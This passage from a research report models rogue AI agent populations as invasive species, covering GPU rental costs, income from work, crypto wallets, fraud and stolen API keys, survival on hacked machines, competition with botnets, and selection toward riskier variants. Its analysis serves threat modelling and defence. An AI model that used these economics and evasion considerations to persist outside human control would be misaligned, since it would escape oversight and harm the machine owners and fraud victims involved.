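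Money did not always guarantee a machine either. SemiAnalysis lists H100s rented without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of GPUs to buying drugs. A single GPU is easier to find than a cluster, but rogue agents would still be bidding against other customers for it.

An agent that could no longer afford a GPU could still survive in storage, which is cheap. At Runpod's rate of $0.07 per gigabyte per month, keeping the 54 gigabytes of a model with 27 billion weights would cost about $4 a month. An agent that used an open-weight model could store even less, since it could download the model again. Either way, the agent would need money for a GPU before it could run again.

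### Sharing a GPU

Several agents can split the rent on a GPU if one copy of a model serves them all. An A100 could serve three to six agents, according to the estimate used for carrying capacity. It rents for $1,526 a month, so each agent's share would be $509 with three agents or $254 with six.

Ornn's figures suggest that sharing a GPU could lower costs much further. Ornn calculates that a rented A100 running a model with 70 billion weights can produce a million output tokens for $0.28 when fully busy, or $0.75 under more ordinary conditions. An agent that wrote 50 million tokens a month would then cost $14 to $38. But these figures come from benchmarks that keep a GPU busy with many requests at once. Long-running agents usually send long histories with each request, so a GPU can serve fewer of them. The higher estimates of $254 to $509 are therefore probably more realistic for agents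 like those in the Toronto worm experiment.

Sharing also makes agents depend on one another. If three of the six stopped earning, the others' share of the rent would double. If the hosting company closed the account, all six would stop running at once.

### The ceiling set by a limited market

Even cheap agents need someone to pay them. If the whole population can earn at most M a year and each unit's upkeep is c, the number of units cannot stay above

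N = M/c

An illustrative income of $10 million a year would support about 830 agents if each rented its own GPU for $12,000 a year (about $1.37 an hour). If six agents shared each GPU, the same income would support about 5,000 agents on the same 830 GPUs.

The population also has to pay for replacements, which lowers the limit to

N = M/(c + mS)

where m is now the fraction of units lost per year. If a fifth of the units disappeared each month and each replacement cost $1,000, replacements would add $2,400 a year per unit. The limit would fall from about 830 to 690.

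This ceiling may have little effect until the population is close to it. Suppose that one unit can earn at most $20,000 a year, however much work is available. The first 500 units can all earn that much. Beyond 500, each new unit takes work from the others. At 830, average income has fallen to $12,000 and growth stops. Under the logistic equation, by contrast, growth would slow from the start.

If agents shared a market, the loss rate μ in Crawley and Tanaka's equation would rise with N, because each new agent would lower the others' income and push more of them towards bankruptcy.

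Agents could raise M by finding new kinds of work, or lower it by flooding a market with so much cheap work that customers spent less in total. Qu and colleagues expect profitable opportunities to decay over time. Renting the 13,000 GPUs in the middle estimate of carrying capacity would cost $156 million a year at $12,000 each. Unless agents could earn on that scale, money would limit a population of renters long before the number of GPUs did.

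### What agents have earned

Most tests of paid work measure whether an agent can finish a task, not whether it can earn enough to cover its upkeep. The Remote Labor Index of 2025, for example, used freelance projects in fields such as game development, 3D animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% on it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the current rate is probably higher.

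A success rate of 2.5% would not by itself rule out a profit. If each attempt took two hours, an agent renting a GPU for $1,526 a month could make 365 attempts in that time and succeed about nine times. It would cover its rent if each success paid about $167. It would have more trouble finding 365 clients a month, about 356 of whom would get unusable work and might complain or leave bad reviews.

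Qu and colleagues also describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or ten cents a post. At that rate, it would earn about $870 a month, enough to rent an A100 at Runpod's lowest rate but not at its standard rate. This figure comes from a single report of one week's income and doesn't subtract any costs. Qu and colleagues point out that the field lacks tests that measure income and costs together, even though some agents use so many tokens that they could complete a job and still lose money on it.

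Running a business also requires an agent to avoid expensive mistakes for weeks at a time. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. It sold some items below cost, gave discounts and ended with less money than it started with. In a later phase with newer models, the shop stopped losing money in most weeks. Neither phase tested whether the agent could pay for its own computing power, and Anthropic provided the premises and most of the customers.

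Qu and colleagues think reliability over long periods is a central obstacle, because agents build on their own earlier output and a small early error can spoil everything that follows. An agent that rewrites its own instructions to fix such problems may also break something that used to work.

### Money from human backers

Some of the money that agents receive is support from people rather than payment for work. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and have to pay for their hosting with the proceeds. Agents that do well can produce offspring. The population resembles a self-funding one, but its money comes from people who buy the tokens, perhaps because they find the experiment interesting or hope to sell at a profit. This income could disappear as soon as buyers lost interest, so it is weak evidence that agents could support themselves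 by selling useful work.

Several research groups have tested agents that trade shares or cryptocurrency, but trading has a similar problem because it requires starting capital. At a return of 1% a month after trading costs, an agent would need about $153,000 to cover monthly upkeep of $1,526. A new agent would almost certainly have to get that money from someone else.

Developers might also fund agents in the hope of a return. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

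| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Effect on the population |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each agent keeps what it earns | The developer can neither profit nor cut off funds |
| Shared wallet | All agents and the developer use one fund | The developer can stop growth by withdrawing the money |
| Two wallets | Each agent keeps some money and passes part of its surplus to the developer | Agents stay independent but grow more slowly |

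In the earlier example, passing on half of the $300 surplus would increase the time needed to fund a new unit from five months to ten. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

A subsidy can sustain a population of agents, as a steady supply of newcomers can sustain a population in biology. A backer who paid $120,000 a year could keep ten units running at $12,000 each, but they would stop when the payments did. If the backer lost interest or control and the units kept earning money, they could become rogue.

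People have some influence over agents that earn money from customers, which they don't have over agents that steal it. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection can favour AI systems that help people, but only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them. Customers do roughly this when they pay for good work. The model is about people restoring AI systems after failures, so applying it to wages is an extension.

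### Illegal income

Crime could give agents a much larger M. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. One thousandth of that would pay for nearly 1,400 units at $12,000 each. The comparison is rough because many victims never report a crime, criminals don't keep everything their victims lose, and agents might not be able to take as much as human criminals did. Fraud would also create victims and lead to investigations, so a population that lived on it would probably lose more units.

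An agent that steals computing power does not need to handle money. The security company GajShield describes a case in which attackers stole an API key from METR and used about $600,000 of AI credits. If model access costs $10 an hour per agent, those credits would run about 80 agents for a month. The attackers did not need a bank account or a buyer for stolen goods, but they could spend the credits only on that provider's models, and only until someone cancelled the key.

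### Whether earning or spending is harder

An agent that earns money still has to receive it and turn it into computing power. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that today's agents cannot hold assets or receive payments directly because they have no legal identity, and that systems designed for people cannot support truly independent agents. Qu and colleagues agree that banks are a serious obstacle, but think agents can avoid them by using cryptocurrency. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and some companies that sell model access or cloud servers already accept cryptocurrency.

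An agent with a wallet may still have trouble getting paid, because many customers pay through banks or freelance platforms, which often ask who they are paying. The agent's hosting company can also close its account. Qu and colleagues call this a choke point, because the agent then stops however much money it has.

There are good arguments on both sides about whether agents would find it harder to earn money or to spend it on computing power. Spending may be harder because online crime is already widespread and difficult to stop, whereas companies that supply computing power can refuse a customer or end a rental. A large group of agents would also need a lot of hardware, which would make the group easier to notice. But earning could be harder because many companies rent out GPUs, some ask few questions, and a small rental looks like any other. On this view, the main unknown is whether agents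 can make a steady profit.

Whether agents could pay for their own upkeep probably depends on how many there are. One agent needs about $1,500 a month to rent an A100. A single rental is unlikely to attract attention, so earning the money is likely to be harder than avoiding notice. A population that rented 13,000 A100s would need nearly $20 million a month. Even if it could earn that much, it would need many accounts in a market with limited spare capacity, and any pattern the accounts shared could expose them. Stricter identity checks would therefore limit large populations more than small ones, unless the checks were strict enough to stop small rentals too.

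### Why stolen machines are cheap but short-lived

Agents on hacked machines pay no rent, because the owners cover the hardware and electricity. They can survive without income, so a shortage of customers does not limit their numbers. But they probably lose machines more often than agents that rent, because owners want to remove intruders, while a hosting company has no reason to end a rental that looks normal and is paid up.

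Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If companies removed agents as soon as they found them, and the daily risk of discovery stayed constant, half of the agents would be gone after ten days and seven-eighths after thirty. The average agent would last about 14 days.

That average lifetime is much longer than the three-hour break-even lifetime of Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests, but only slightly longer than the 12.5 days needed if one machine in 100 were suitable. With one suitable machine in 100, each agent would leave an average of about 1.15 successors, so a modest improvement in detection would make the population shrink. If owners found intruders after a median of eight days, for example, the average lifetime would fall to about 11.5 days, below the 12.5 needed.

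The ten-day figure is for intrusions in general, most of them presumably by people. An agent that slowed the owner's work might be discovered sooner, while one on a neglected machine might last much longer.

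## Competition for hosts, income and computing power

A rogue population would rarely be alone in wanting a poorly secured GPU server or a cheap rental. Its own members would compete whenever two of them tried the same machine or bid for the same job, which the formulas for carrying capacity already take into account. Other populations and lawful users would add to this competition.

Competition differs from removal by defenders, though both can take a machine from a population. A rival keeps the machine it takes, whereas a defender who removes an intruder leaves the machine open to the next one unless someone also fixes the weakness. In August 2025 the FBI shut down a botnet and unintentionally freed nearly 95,000 devices. Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that a rival botnet called Aisuru quickly took more than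 a quarter of them.

### The competitor that can persist on the least

The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule for species that compete for one scarce resource. Each species needs a certain level of the resource, called R*, to replace its losses. R* is different from the R used earlier for the number of successors. The species with the lowest R* keeps growing until it has reduced the resource to that level, which is too low for the other species to replace their losses. If conditions stay constant for long enough, the species with the lowest R* excludes the others.

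For agents that occupy machines, the resource is free hosts. In the carrying-capacity model, a population breaks even when the share of free hosts equals μ/(κp). Suppose two populations compete for 10,000 hosts and neither can evict the other:

| | Fast population | Durable population |
|---|---|---|
| Units added per unit when all hosts are free (κp) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fraction lost per interval (μ) | 20% | 5% |
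| Growth per interval when nearly all hosts are free | 80% | 45% |
| Share of hosts that must be free to break even | 20% | 10% |
| Population size without a competitor | 8,000 | 9,000 |

The fast population would probably fill the hosts first and settle at 8,000 units. If a few durable units then arrived, each would add 0.10 units per interval and lose 0.05, so their number would grow by 5% per interval. As they took more hosts, the free share would fall below 20% and the fast population would shrink until it disappeared, leaving 9,000 durable units. The durable agents would replace the fast ones because they lose units more slowly, even though they are worse at gaining machines.

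Eviction can reverse this result. If fast units could take hosts from durable ones but not vice versa, the fast population would again settle at 8,000. Durable units would then lose hosts to fast units at a rate of 0.8 per interval, far faster than they could replace them.

Among agents that support themselves with their own income, competition favours a low cost per paid job rather than low upkeep. A small agent that costs $1,500 a month and completes ten jobs in that time must earn $150 per job to break even. A larger one that costs $4,000 and completes 40 needs only $100 per job, so it could undercut the small agent until that agent ran out of money. If both did simple work equally fast, the small agent would win because its cost per job would be lower.

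Competitors can coexist if different resources limit them. In experiments Tilman published in 1977, one freshwater alga won when phosphate was scarce and another when silicate was scarce, but both survived when each was short of a different nutrient. *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the success and impact of invasions among laboratory bacteria depend on both how much the competitors' needs differ and how well each competes. Similarly, a model that fits on one GPU could persist on machines too small for a model that needs two, even if the larger model won every machine that both could use.

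### Crowded environments and sudden openings

Charles Elton argued in his 1958 book that communities with many species resist newcomers, an effect ecologists now call biotic resistance. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion*, he reasoned that many species leave few resources unused and that a complex food web is more likely to contain a predator or parasite that can control the newcomer. Field studies have produced conflicting results.

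In 2000, Mark Davis, Philip Grime and Ken Thompson argued instead that a plant community is open to invasion when it has unused resources, either because supply has risen suddenly or because something has killed or damaged the resident plants. A species could therefore fail to invade a meadow one year and succeed the next, even if the number of resident species stayed the same.

In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a community open to newcomers. They collected 80 kinds of bacteria from soil, leaves and river water, and built 17 communities from random sets of 20. Every day they diluted each community 30-fold into fresh food. After six days they added a new species, and after another six they checked whether it made up more than 0.08% of the community. They repeated this with seven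 to nine invaders per community.

Invaders succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts in the nine communities that had settled into a stable state, and in 8 of 61 attempts in the eight communities whose populations kept rising and falling. The fluctuating communities also had about twice as many surviving species, so invasions succeeded more often in the more diverse communities, contrary to Elton's prediction.

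Communities given less food also went against Elton's prediction. They tended to keep more of their original species because competition was weaker, yet invaders succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 7% in communities given more food. Extra food increased competition because the bacteria changed the acidity of their surroundings more. Elton's prediction held only when the researchers varied the number of starting species. In the low-food communities, starting with 20 species instead of 12 cut the invaders' success rate from 85% to 56%. A species' growth rate when grown alone poorly predicted whether it could invade, and the fastest-growing invader succeeded in only 2 of 37 attempts.

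Hu and colleagues suggest that fluctuations open temporary gaps for newcomers. This fits the idea of Davis and colleagues, but Hu's team did not measure unused resources directly. They also added a small amount of the invader each day, so its survival is not quite the same as establishment. Jonathan Levine, an ecologist quoted by Quanta Magazine, doubts that such fast fluctuations matter much in forests or grasslands, where plants can live for decades.

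Resistance can also affect how an invasion spreads. Ye, Shalev and Ratzke (2025) found in *Biotic resistance predictably shifts microbial invasion regimes* that invading microbes advanced steadily, advanced in pulses or, when the resident microbes resisted strongly enough, stopped completely.

Findings about bacteria can't show how crowded the internet is, but the August 2025 takedown closely matches the idea of Davis and colleagues, because it removed the resident botnet and left its devices open to others. The disclosure of a new software flaw or the collapse of a company with many servers might create a similar opening for rogue agents. Such an opening would be easy to miss in an average taken over several years.

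### Lawful customers

Agents that rent GPUs would compete with companies, universities and hobbyists. Demand from these customers can raise prices beyond what agents can pay, even if the customers don't know the agents exist. An agent that earns $1,800 a month can pay at most about $2.47 an hour for continuous use. It could not have afforded an H100 at the March 2026 average of $2.80 an hour given by SemiAnalysis, but it could have rented an A100 at Runpod's November prices.

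This protection weakens when lawful demand falls or supply grows. GPUs remain in data centres after a customer leaves, so a slump in the AI industry could make a lot of hardware cheap at once. If the price of an H100 fell to $2 an hour, the example agent could afford to rent one. Lawful demand also does little to limit agents' use of hacked machines, except by keeping those machines busy.

Lawful companies would also compete for the agents' income. A company that sells the work of its own AI agents can rent computing power in bulk and doesn't have to replace units that someone shuts down, so it can probably charge less per job than a rogue population with a similar model. Tilman's rule then predicts that rogue agents would lose most ordinary work and survive mainly on work that lawful companies refuse to do. Nobody has tested this prediction, but if it is right, competition would reduce the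 rogue agents' income and push them towards crime.

### Criminals on the same machines

Criminals already fight over the kind of hardware that self-hosted agents would need. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign against servers running Ray, an open-source system that spreads AI work across many machines. The attackers used the servers mainly to mine cryptocurrency and targeted those with powerful GPUs, particularly A100s. Several groups competed for the same servers, using software that shut down rivals' mining programs, and often the owner's own work, and tried to stop the rivals from returning.

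The two researchers work for the security company Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks. They directly observed the software that removes rivals, but did not count how often it succeeded. They also found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in their earlier research. This figure overstates the number of usable hosts, because some of the servers were decoys and only some were vulnerable. The researchers do not report how many had suitable GPUs.

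A mining program can run on spare processing power, but an agent needs enough free memory for a whole model. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw a case in which about 24 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use, apparently by a hidden miner. If that were all on one 80-gigabyte card, 56 gigabytes would remain, barely enough for a model with 27 billion weights and too little to serve many requests. The agent would have to remove the miner or find another machine. Agents may be good at removing miners, since existing software does it automatically, but no published experiment has tested them against a rival program that resists removal.

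Competition for routers, cameras and other small devices has been documented for longer. After the Mirai botnet's code became public, other criminals built dozens of variants, and *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* studies how these variants competed for the same devices. Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes criminal groups competing for home routers because the botnet with the most routers is the most powerful. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that by October 2025 Aisuru had outcompeted almost all other botnets of this type and controlled an estimated 300,000 devices.

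That looks like incomplete competitive exclusion. In March 2026, authorities seized infrastructure belonging to four botnets at once: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. SecurityWeek reports that JackSkid had issued 90,000 attack commands. The botnets may have relied on partly different devices, or Aisuru may not have had enough time to displace the others.

Aisuru also recovered at least partly from the seizure. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that only 9% of the reported addresses of Aisuru's control servers were still active afterwards, but the total number of reported control servers more than doubled from its level before the seizure. This total does not include infected devices, and closer attention from researchers could explain some of the increase.

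Most of these small devices can't run a capable model, so a botnet of 300,000 of them takes almost no computing power away from rogue agents.

### Other rogue agents

No one has observed two rogue populations competing, so the evidence comes from models. Lo and Zhao treat related AI systems as lineages that compete for computing power, money and attention. In their model, the behaviour that produces the most copies becomes more common, even if no system intends to reproduce. If a shared weakness removed most of one lineage, a rival without that weakness could take over the vacated machines, much as Aisuru did.

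Rival agents might also make each other easier for defenders to find. Two programs that repeatedly evicted each other from a server would disrupt its owner's work more than one that stayed quiet. This is a guess based on how owners usually detect intruders.

### An experiment on sharing a limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether more capable agents divide a resource more efficiently depends on how scarce it is. In his game, seven agents decided in each round whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They saw how many had tried in recent rounds, but did not know the limit. If too many tried, the resource overloaded, and those that had tried lost a point while the others gained one. Otherwise the scores were reversed.

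Johnson compared identical and varied models, with and without learning, and then let agents form groups with others that behaved similarly. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population overloaded the resource least. Populations of varied, learning agents almost never overloaded it once capacity exceeded about 60% of the number of agents. Further runs with 11 and 15 agents showed a similar crossover.

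Some agents did very well even though the population as a whole did badly. When the resource could serve only one agent, the population that formed groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time, but agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84.2% of their rounds.

The headline result depends heavily on how Johnson defined the simplest population. He calculated its behaviour instead of running real models, and assumed that each agent would try with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. With one place and seven agents, each would try one time in seven, and the resource would overload in only about 26% of rounds. These hypothetical agents therefore start with the right average rate, which the real ones had no way to know. Johnson also uses "more sophisticated" to mean more varied, able to learn or able to form groups, not better at difficult tasks. The models were tiny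 by current standards, with 124 million to 410 million weights, though Johnson cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

The nearest equivalent for rogue agents is several of them sharing one copy of a model. If an A100 can handle three requests at once and seven agents depend on it, the ratio of capacity to agents is 0.43, below one half, where learning made matters worse in the experiment. But requests to a model can usually wait in a queue, so an overload would often cause delay instead of failure. Agents that communicated could also take turns, whereas Johnson's agents could not exchange messages. His agents also did not multiply or disappear, and they scored points for holding back, which would not earn a rogue agent money for rent. The experiment gives reason to doubt that capable agents will always share well, but no reason to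 expect a threshold of one half outside the game.

### Protective software that occupies machines

If crowding keeps newcomers out, people could in principle fill machines with harmless software before or during an invasion. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a version of this idea called "digital vermin", which would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power that a rogue AI needed. They would compete with the rogue AI wherever it spread, not only on vacant machines. He also discusses "hunter/killer AI", which would seek out the rogue AI and delete it. Both proposals are speculative, and he discusses them only for a catastrophe in which a rogue AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government.

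In the carrying-capacity formula, a host that protective software occupies permanently has the same effect as a closed one. Filling 80% of the 10,000 hosts would therefore eliminate the fast population in the earlier example, if its agents could not evict the software and kept wasting attempts on those hosts. But owners who would allow someone to install protective software could have the weakness fixed instead, which would achieve the same thing without using any computing power. The software adds protection mainly on machines whose owners can't or won't fix them, and it would usually have to break into those machines.

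Software that had to spread by itself would find it harder to exclude the rogue population. By Tilman's rule, it could do so without evicting rogue agents from their hosts only if it could persist with fewer free hosts than they need. Defenders would therefore have to release a program that was a better invader than the one they wanted to stop. That program could be just as hard to remove, and until then it would take computing power from hospitals, banks and anyone else whose machines it ran on.

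Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch but points out that the rogue AI might find it and use it. Hunter/killer AI involves a similar trade-off between strength and control, because restrictions that keep it obedient might also make it lose to the rogue AI. But governments could give it whole data centres, so it would not need to occupy anyone else's machines. This would be a big advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for hardware.

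### Whether competition protects people

Competition can keep an individual population small, but it does not necessarily reduce the total number of rogue agents. When the durable population replaced the fast one in the example, the total rose from 8,000 to 9,000. The durable population was also harder to eliminate, because it would last until 90% of the hosts were closed, while closing 80% would have ended the fast one. If agents can evict one another, those that seize machines most effectively are likely to win, which could be worse for owners than a larger number of less aggressive agents.

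Competition between rogue populations is weakest when they are small, which is also when stopping them would be easiest. For example, two new populations with 50 units each among 10,000 hosts would waste only about 1% of their attempts on machines that one of them already held. Only competitors that are already numerous, such as lawful customers and established criminals, could do much to prevent a new rogue population from establishing itself. Relying on the criminals would mean tolerating the harm they cause, and the next successful takedown of those criminals could suddenly remove the protection.

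Small populations might also gain more by cooperating than by competing. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, the critical size is about 463, so two populations of 300 would both be expected to shrink. A combined population of 600 would succeed in about 20.7% of attempts, just above the 20% it needed, and would grow slightly on average. This result depends on Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that all 600 can use whatever a joint attempt gains. But as free hosts ran out, each group would have more reason to keep its discoveries to itself.

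Biologists have seen a relationship between microbes change in a similar way. *Microbial invasion of a toxic medium is facilitated by a resident community* reports that resident microbes at first helped a newcomer survive in a toxic liquid, but hindered it after the two had evolved together. No one knows whether rogue agents from different developers would cooperate at all, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face together all came from OpenAI.

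## Lag phases: why a small population may grow late

Competition does little to limit the growth of a small population, yet some introduced species stay rare for decades before they spread rapidly. Ecologists call this delay a lag phase. If rogue AI agents could go through a lag phase, a population that seemed too small to matter might later grow quickly.

### Three patterns that look alike

A very small population that grows exponentially at a constant rate adds few members at first. *Lag times and exotic species* (Crooks, 2005) calls this an inherent lag. In a prolonged lag, the growth rate itself is lower at first and rises later. A third possibility is that the population was growing all along and nobody noticed.

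The table compares a population that doubles every month with one that stays at four units until month 7 and then quadruples every month.

| Month | Doubles every month | Stays at 4, then quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 4 |
| 7 | 128 | 4 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 9 | 512 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

On a chart tall enough to show 4,096 units, both populations look almost flat for seven months, but only the second has a true lag. The ratio of each month's count to the previous month's is always two for the first population, but jumps from one to four for the second. If nobody noticed either population until it passed 1,000 units, both would seem to appear suddenly, and there would be no earlier counts to tell them apart.

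In *Population growth lags in introduced species*, Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021) looked for true lags in 36 introduced populations of deer, sheep, camels and other hoofed animals by comparing the time each population took to double with the shortest time its breeding rate would allow. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska grew from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years, almost as fast as they could. One population of sika deer in the United States took 7.1 years to double when 2.3 would have been possible. The researchers classed 17 of the 36 populations as having prolonged lags. But 28 of their source studies gave only a starting count and one taken years later, which is enough to calculate an average growth rate but not to tell whether growth was slow throughout or slow and then fast.

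A population can go undetected for years. According to *Biotic Invasion*, another chapter of the National Academies review, Asian long-horned beetles and pine shoot beetles had been established for at least five or ten years before anyone detected them. In Halifax, Nova Scotia, people collected brown spruce long-horned beetles as early as 1990 but mistook them for a native species until 2000, when many trees were dying. Investigators could similarly mistake a rogue agent for a human intruder.

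### How common lags are in plants

Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?*, studied non-native trees and shrubs in Berlin and Brandenburg. For the 184 species he could date, an average of 147 years passed between the first planting and the first spread outside cultivation. He expected more species to spread, such as the foxglove tree, which was first recorded growing wild in Berlin in October 1995.

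However, the plants spent much of the 147 years in gardens, before any introduction to the wild. The average also covers only species that eventually spread. People grew about 3,150 non-native woody species in Germany, and only 210 had begun to spread in the region.

Robeck, Essl and colleagues studied plants that had already established in the wild in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (2024). They used dated herbarium specimens of 3,505 species from nine regions. For each of 5,711 combinations of species and region, they tested whether the yearly number of specimens began to rise faster after some date. Their model accounted for the total number of alien plants collected each year, because a burst of collecting can look like a burst of growth.

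They found a lag in 35% of cases. The lags averaged about 40 years, and the longest, for the sycamore in the United Kingdom, lasted 320 years. They concluded that ecologists had overestimated how common lags are, partly because earlier studies used running totals instead of yearly counts. But the sample left out species with fewer than 15 specimens, so it probably missed many that were still rare.

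Whether a plant has a lag seems to depend at least as much on location as on the species. Of 1,292 species that had established in more than one region, 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others, 30% never had one and 12% always did. Among species with enough records to test, 81% grew in a significantly different climate after the lag than during it. They may have started to spread because they reached places that suited them better, but Robeck and colleagues could not rule out uneven sampling or changes in the plants.

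Explanations of a lag made after it has ended can easily be wrong. Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, simulated a species spreading across a fragmented landscape and ended its lag with a sudden change in how it dispersed. Even in this simulation, they could barely predict lags, and coincidences in timing could suggest the wrong cause.

More frequent introductions can shorten the wait. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* predicts that the time between introduction and establishment falls as gardeners and nurseries become more active, and historical records support this. The same should apply to AI agents. If one agent escaped each month and each had a 2% chance of founding a lasting population, the average wait would be about four years. With ten escapes a month, it would be about five and a half months. Neither wait would be a lag phase in the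 strict sense, because escapes would fail until one succeeded, and no small population would survive throughout.

### How a population could stay small without dying out

A true lag requires a population to survive while it is small, which is unlikely if it only just replaces its losses. Suppose ten independent units each leave one successor on average. Under the Poisson assumption used earlier, the chance that any descendants remain after 50 generations is only about one in three. Fifty generations would take about two years if each lasted 14 days, the average lifetime estimated earlier for agents on hacked machines.

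A population that could grow but has few usable hosts is much less likely to die out. In the earlier model with κp = 1 and a loss rate of 20%, 200 usable hosts would support 160 units. These units would quickly replace any losses, so the population could stay near that size for a long time. A population could also stay small without dying out if new agents kept arriving or if stored copies were occasionally restarted.

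### Changes in the environment

Crooks notes that long lags can end when either the invader or its environment changes. Kelly and colleagues describe how the heath banksia, a shrub that thrives after fire, stayed rare in South Africa for over 40 years until several fires made it spread rapidly.

For agents on hacked machines, a new software flaw could have the same effect as a fire. If a flaw raised the number of usable hosts in the example from 200 to 10,000, the 160 units would grow to more than 5,000 within seven intervals. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such event, a burst of critical flaws in October 2026 that became known as "Black October". But owners start fixing a flaw once they know about it, so the new hosts may be secured before a small population can spread to them. Agents that found and exploited flaws quickly would have an advantage.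 *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

For agents that pay rent, the equivalent would be a fall in GPU prices. Suppose a unit earns $1,550 a month, spends $1,500 on rent and needs $1,500 to start another unit. If no units are shut down, the population grows by 3.3% a month and doubles every 21 months. If rent fell by $250, or one sixth, the monthly surplus would rise from $50 to $300, and the population would grow six times as fast, doubling in less than four months.

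Chip rents can rise even while the supply of chips grows. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months, but A100 rents rose in 2026.

### Reaching a critical size

Cooperation can produce a lag even if nothing in the environment changes. A population just above its critical size grows very slowly because its gains barely exceed its losses. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, where the critical size is about 463, a population of 500 would take about 80 intervals to reach 1,000 but only about 50 more to reach 10,000.

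These figures are averages, and most populations of 500 in that example would shrink. A population below the critical size should also shrink, so it could survive a lag phase only if it received new members, stored copies of its agents or joined another group. The explanation therefore works best for a population that is already fairly large or has outside support.

### Selection among variants

A species may also adapt to its new home through natural selection. *Biotic Invasion* calls this an attractive explanation for late growth but says evidence for it in higher plants and animals has been hard to find.

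Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows how selection could make a population of AI agents riskier even if no variant changes its behaviour. In his model, agents permitted to reproduce sometimes produce an unauthorised descendant. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents are cautious, with a 1% chance of doing this per generation, and 10 are risky, with a 51% chance. Each cautious agent leaves one authorised successor and each risky agent leaves two. Successors replace their parents and inherit their type.

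| Generation | Cautious agents | Risky agents | Average chance of an unauthorised descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 16.4% |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 24.5% |
| 4 | 90 | 160 | 33.0% |

The average rises only because risky agents make up more of the population. If a developer had set a limit of 11% and tested the original 100 agents, the population would have passed and then exceeded the limit two generations later.

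The time this takes depends on how much faster the risky variant reproduces. Its odds, meaning the number of risky agents divided by the number of cautious ones, are multiplied by a constant r in each generation. To exceed the limit, the odds must rise from 10/90 to more than 20/80, an increase of 2.25 times. The time needed is

t = ln(2.25)/ln(r)

With r = 2, the population reaches the limit after about 1.2 generations. If risky agents left only 10% more successors than cautious ones, it would take about 8.5 generations, so the population would first exceed the limit in generation 9.

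In a small population, chance can override this advantage. Cadotte considers a population fixed at two agents, starting with one of each type, and finds that the cautious type still has a one-in-five chance of taking over when r = 2.

Selection could also produce a lag in growth. Suppose a rogue population has 990 units of a variant that shrinks by 10% per interval and 10 units of one that grows by 10%. The total falls to about 177 after 23 intervals, then recovers and passes 1,000 by interval 49. Observers who saw only the total would think that the agents in a dying population had suddenly become better at growing, although neither variant had changed. Defenders could cause this pattern if they removed the most conspicuous agents first. Cadotte compares the risk to antimicrobial treatment, which can clear susceptible germs and leave resistant ones to cause later infections.

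These results come from equations and simulations, not observations of real agents. To show that selection was happening in practice, investigators would need records of which agent produced which. The records would have to show that agents differed in their weights, instructions or notes, that their descendants kept these differences, and that the differences caused some agents to leave more descendants than others. Researchers could test this by letting two variants reproduce under the same conditions and comparing the results with a control group in which they assigned reproduction at random. Finding that one agent had discovered a better method would not be enough, because the method might be lost when that agent stopped.

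The Toronto worm experiment met some of these conditions, because its agents sometimes rewrote their own code. But a variant could also spread because it happened to reach a good machine first, so a fair test would need many runs.

### Replacing the model

Surviving agents might not need to wait for selection, because they could switch to a better open-weight model, a change with no close parallel in biology.

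Suppose a population loses 20% of its units each week, and each success adds three units. If each unit has a 5% chance of success per week, the population shrinks by 5% a week, so 1,000 units fall to about 264 in 26 weeks. If the survivors then adopted a model with an 8% chance of success, they would grow by 4% a week and return to 1,000 after about 34 more weeks. A population of 10 would fall to two or three units on average over the first 26 weeks and could easily die out before the new model arrived.

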